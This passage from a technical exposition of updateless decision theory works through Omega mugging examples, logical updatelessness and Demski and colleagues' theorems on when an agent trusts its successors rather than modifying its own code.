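| Pay only if the preliminary bit is 1 | 1/2 × (3/4 × $2 − 1/4 × $1) = $0.625 |

Looking at the preliminary bit helps if Omega keeps that bit the same when it simulates the other outcome. If Omega changes it too, the agent should choose its policy without looking. Appel concludes that an agent should learn everything that the predictor holds fixed, and that logical updatelessness is about influencing the predictor's computation. If this is right, the argument for keeping an early logical prior is much weaker, and the drawbacks of keeping one matter much less.

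### Trust between successive agents

The argument for logical updatelessness assumed that a UDT agent would not want to replace itself. As of 2024, Demski knew of no theorem showing this. Demski and colleagues sketched several such theorems in 2025.

The simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. The result assumes that the environment is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it produces. Rewriting its own code then gives the agent no advantage over behaving as the rewritten code would, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

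Realistic agents cannot plan everything in advance, so the paper also considers an agent that chooses each action separately, without knowing what it will choose later. The assumptions about its prior are much stronger:

- The agent is certain that its other choices will follow the same decision rule.
- It expects this rule to select actions that fit well with its current choice.
- It values "whatever action the rule selects" at least as highly as the best particular action.

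Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The agent must also have expectations about its own expectations. Christiano and colleagues' framework allows this without contradiction, but no real computer could run it.

None of these assumptions requires the prior to be accurate. In particular, the theorem about whole policies holds for any prior under which the environment is fair, including one that gives γ probability 0. An agent with that prior trusts its successor to keep refusing every ticket on γ, so this kind of trust preserves mistakes in the prior along with everything else. The paper does not draw this conclusion, although it acknowledges that a bad prior is a problem.

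They want an agent to act as if it had updated whenever doing so benefits it, and they illustrate this with another mugging. Omega tosses a biased coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $10, and after tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid after heads. Beforehand, the agent sees demonstration tosses, which suggest that heads comes up 95% of the time. If Omega's simulation includes the same demonstration, paying has an expected value of 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, so the agent should refuse. If Omega instead averages over all the demonstrations the agent might have seen, the coin is fair on average, and the agent should pay. UDT correctly refuses in the first case and pays in the second.

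Extending this to mathematics is difficult, because it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent only thinks. Demski and colleagues suggest treating the agent's complete list of current probabilities as the observation. But a sentence that states the whole list is longer than any sentence on it, so a logical inductor hasn't yet assigned it a probability. Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor, Bayesian logical induction, that extends its probabilities to such long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this, with some further conditions, would support a better theorem about trust. In October 2025, Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* took up a suggestion from Garrabrant that instances of a UDT agent might communicate with one another.

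One of the further conditions, due to Soto, is that an agent should believe φ(c) at least as strongly as "for every x, φ(x)", even when φ(c) is very long. If the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, this condition is equivalent to the existential rule of the Sawin–Demski theorem. A computable system that meets it and converges therefore faces the same dilemma as any other fixed program.
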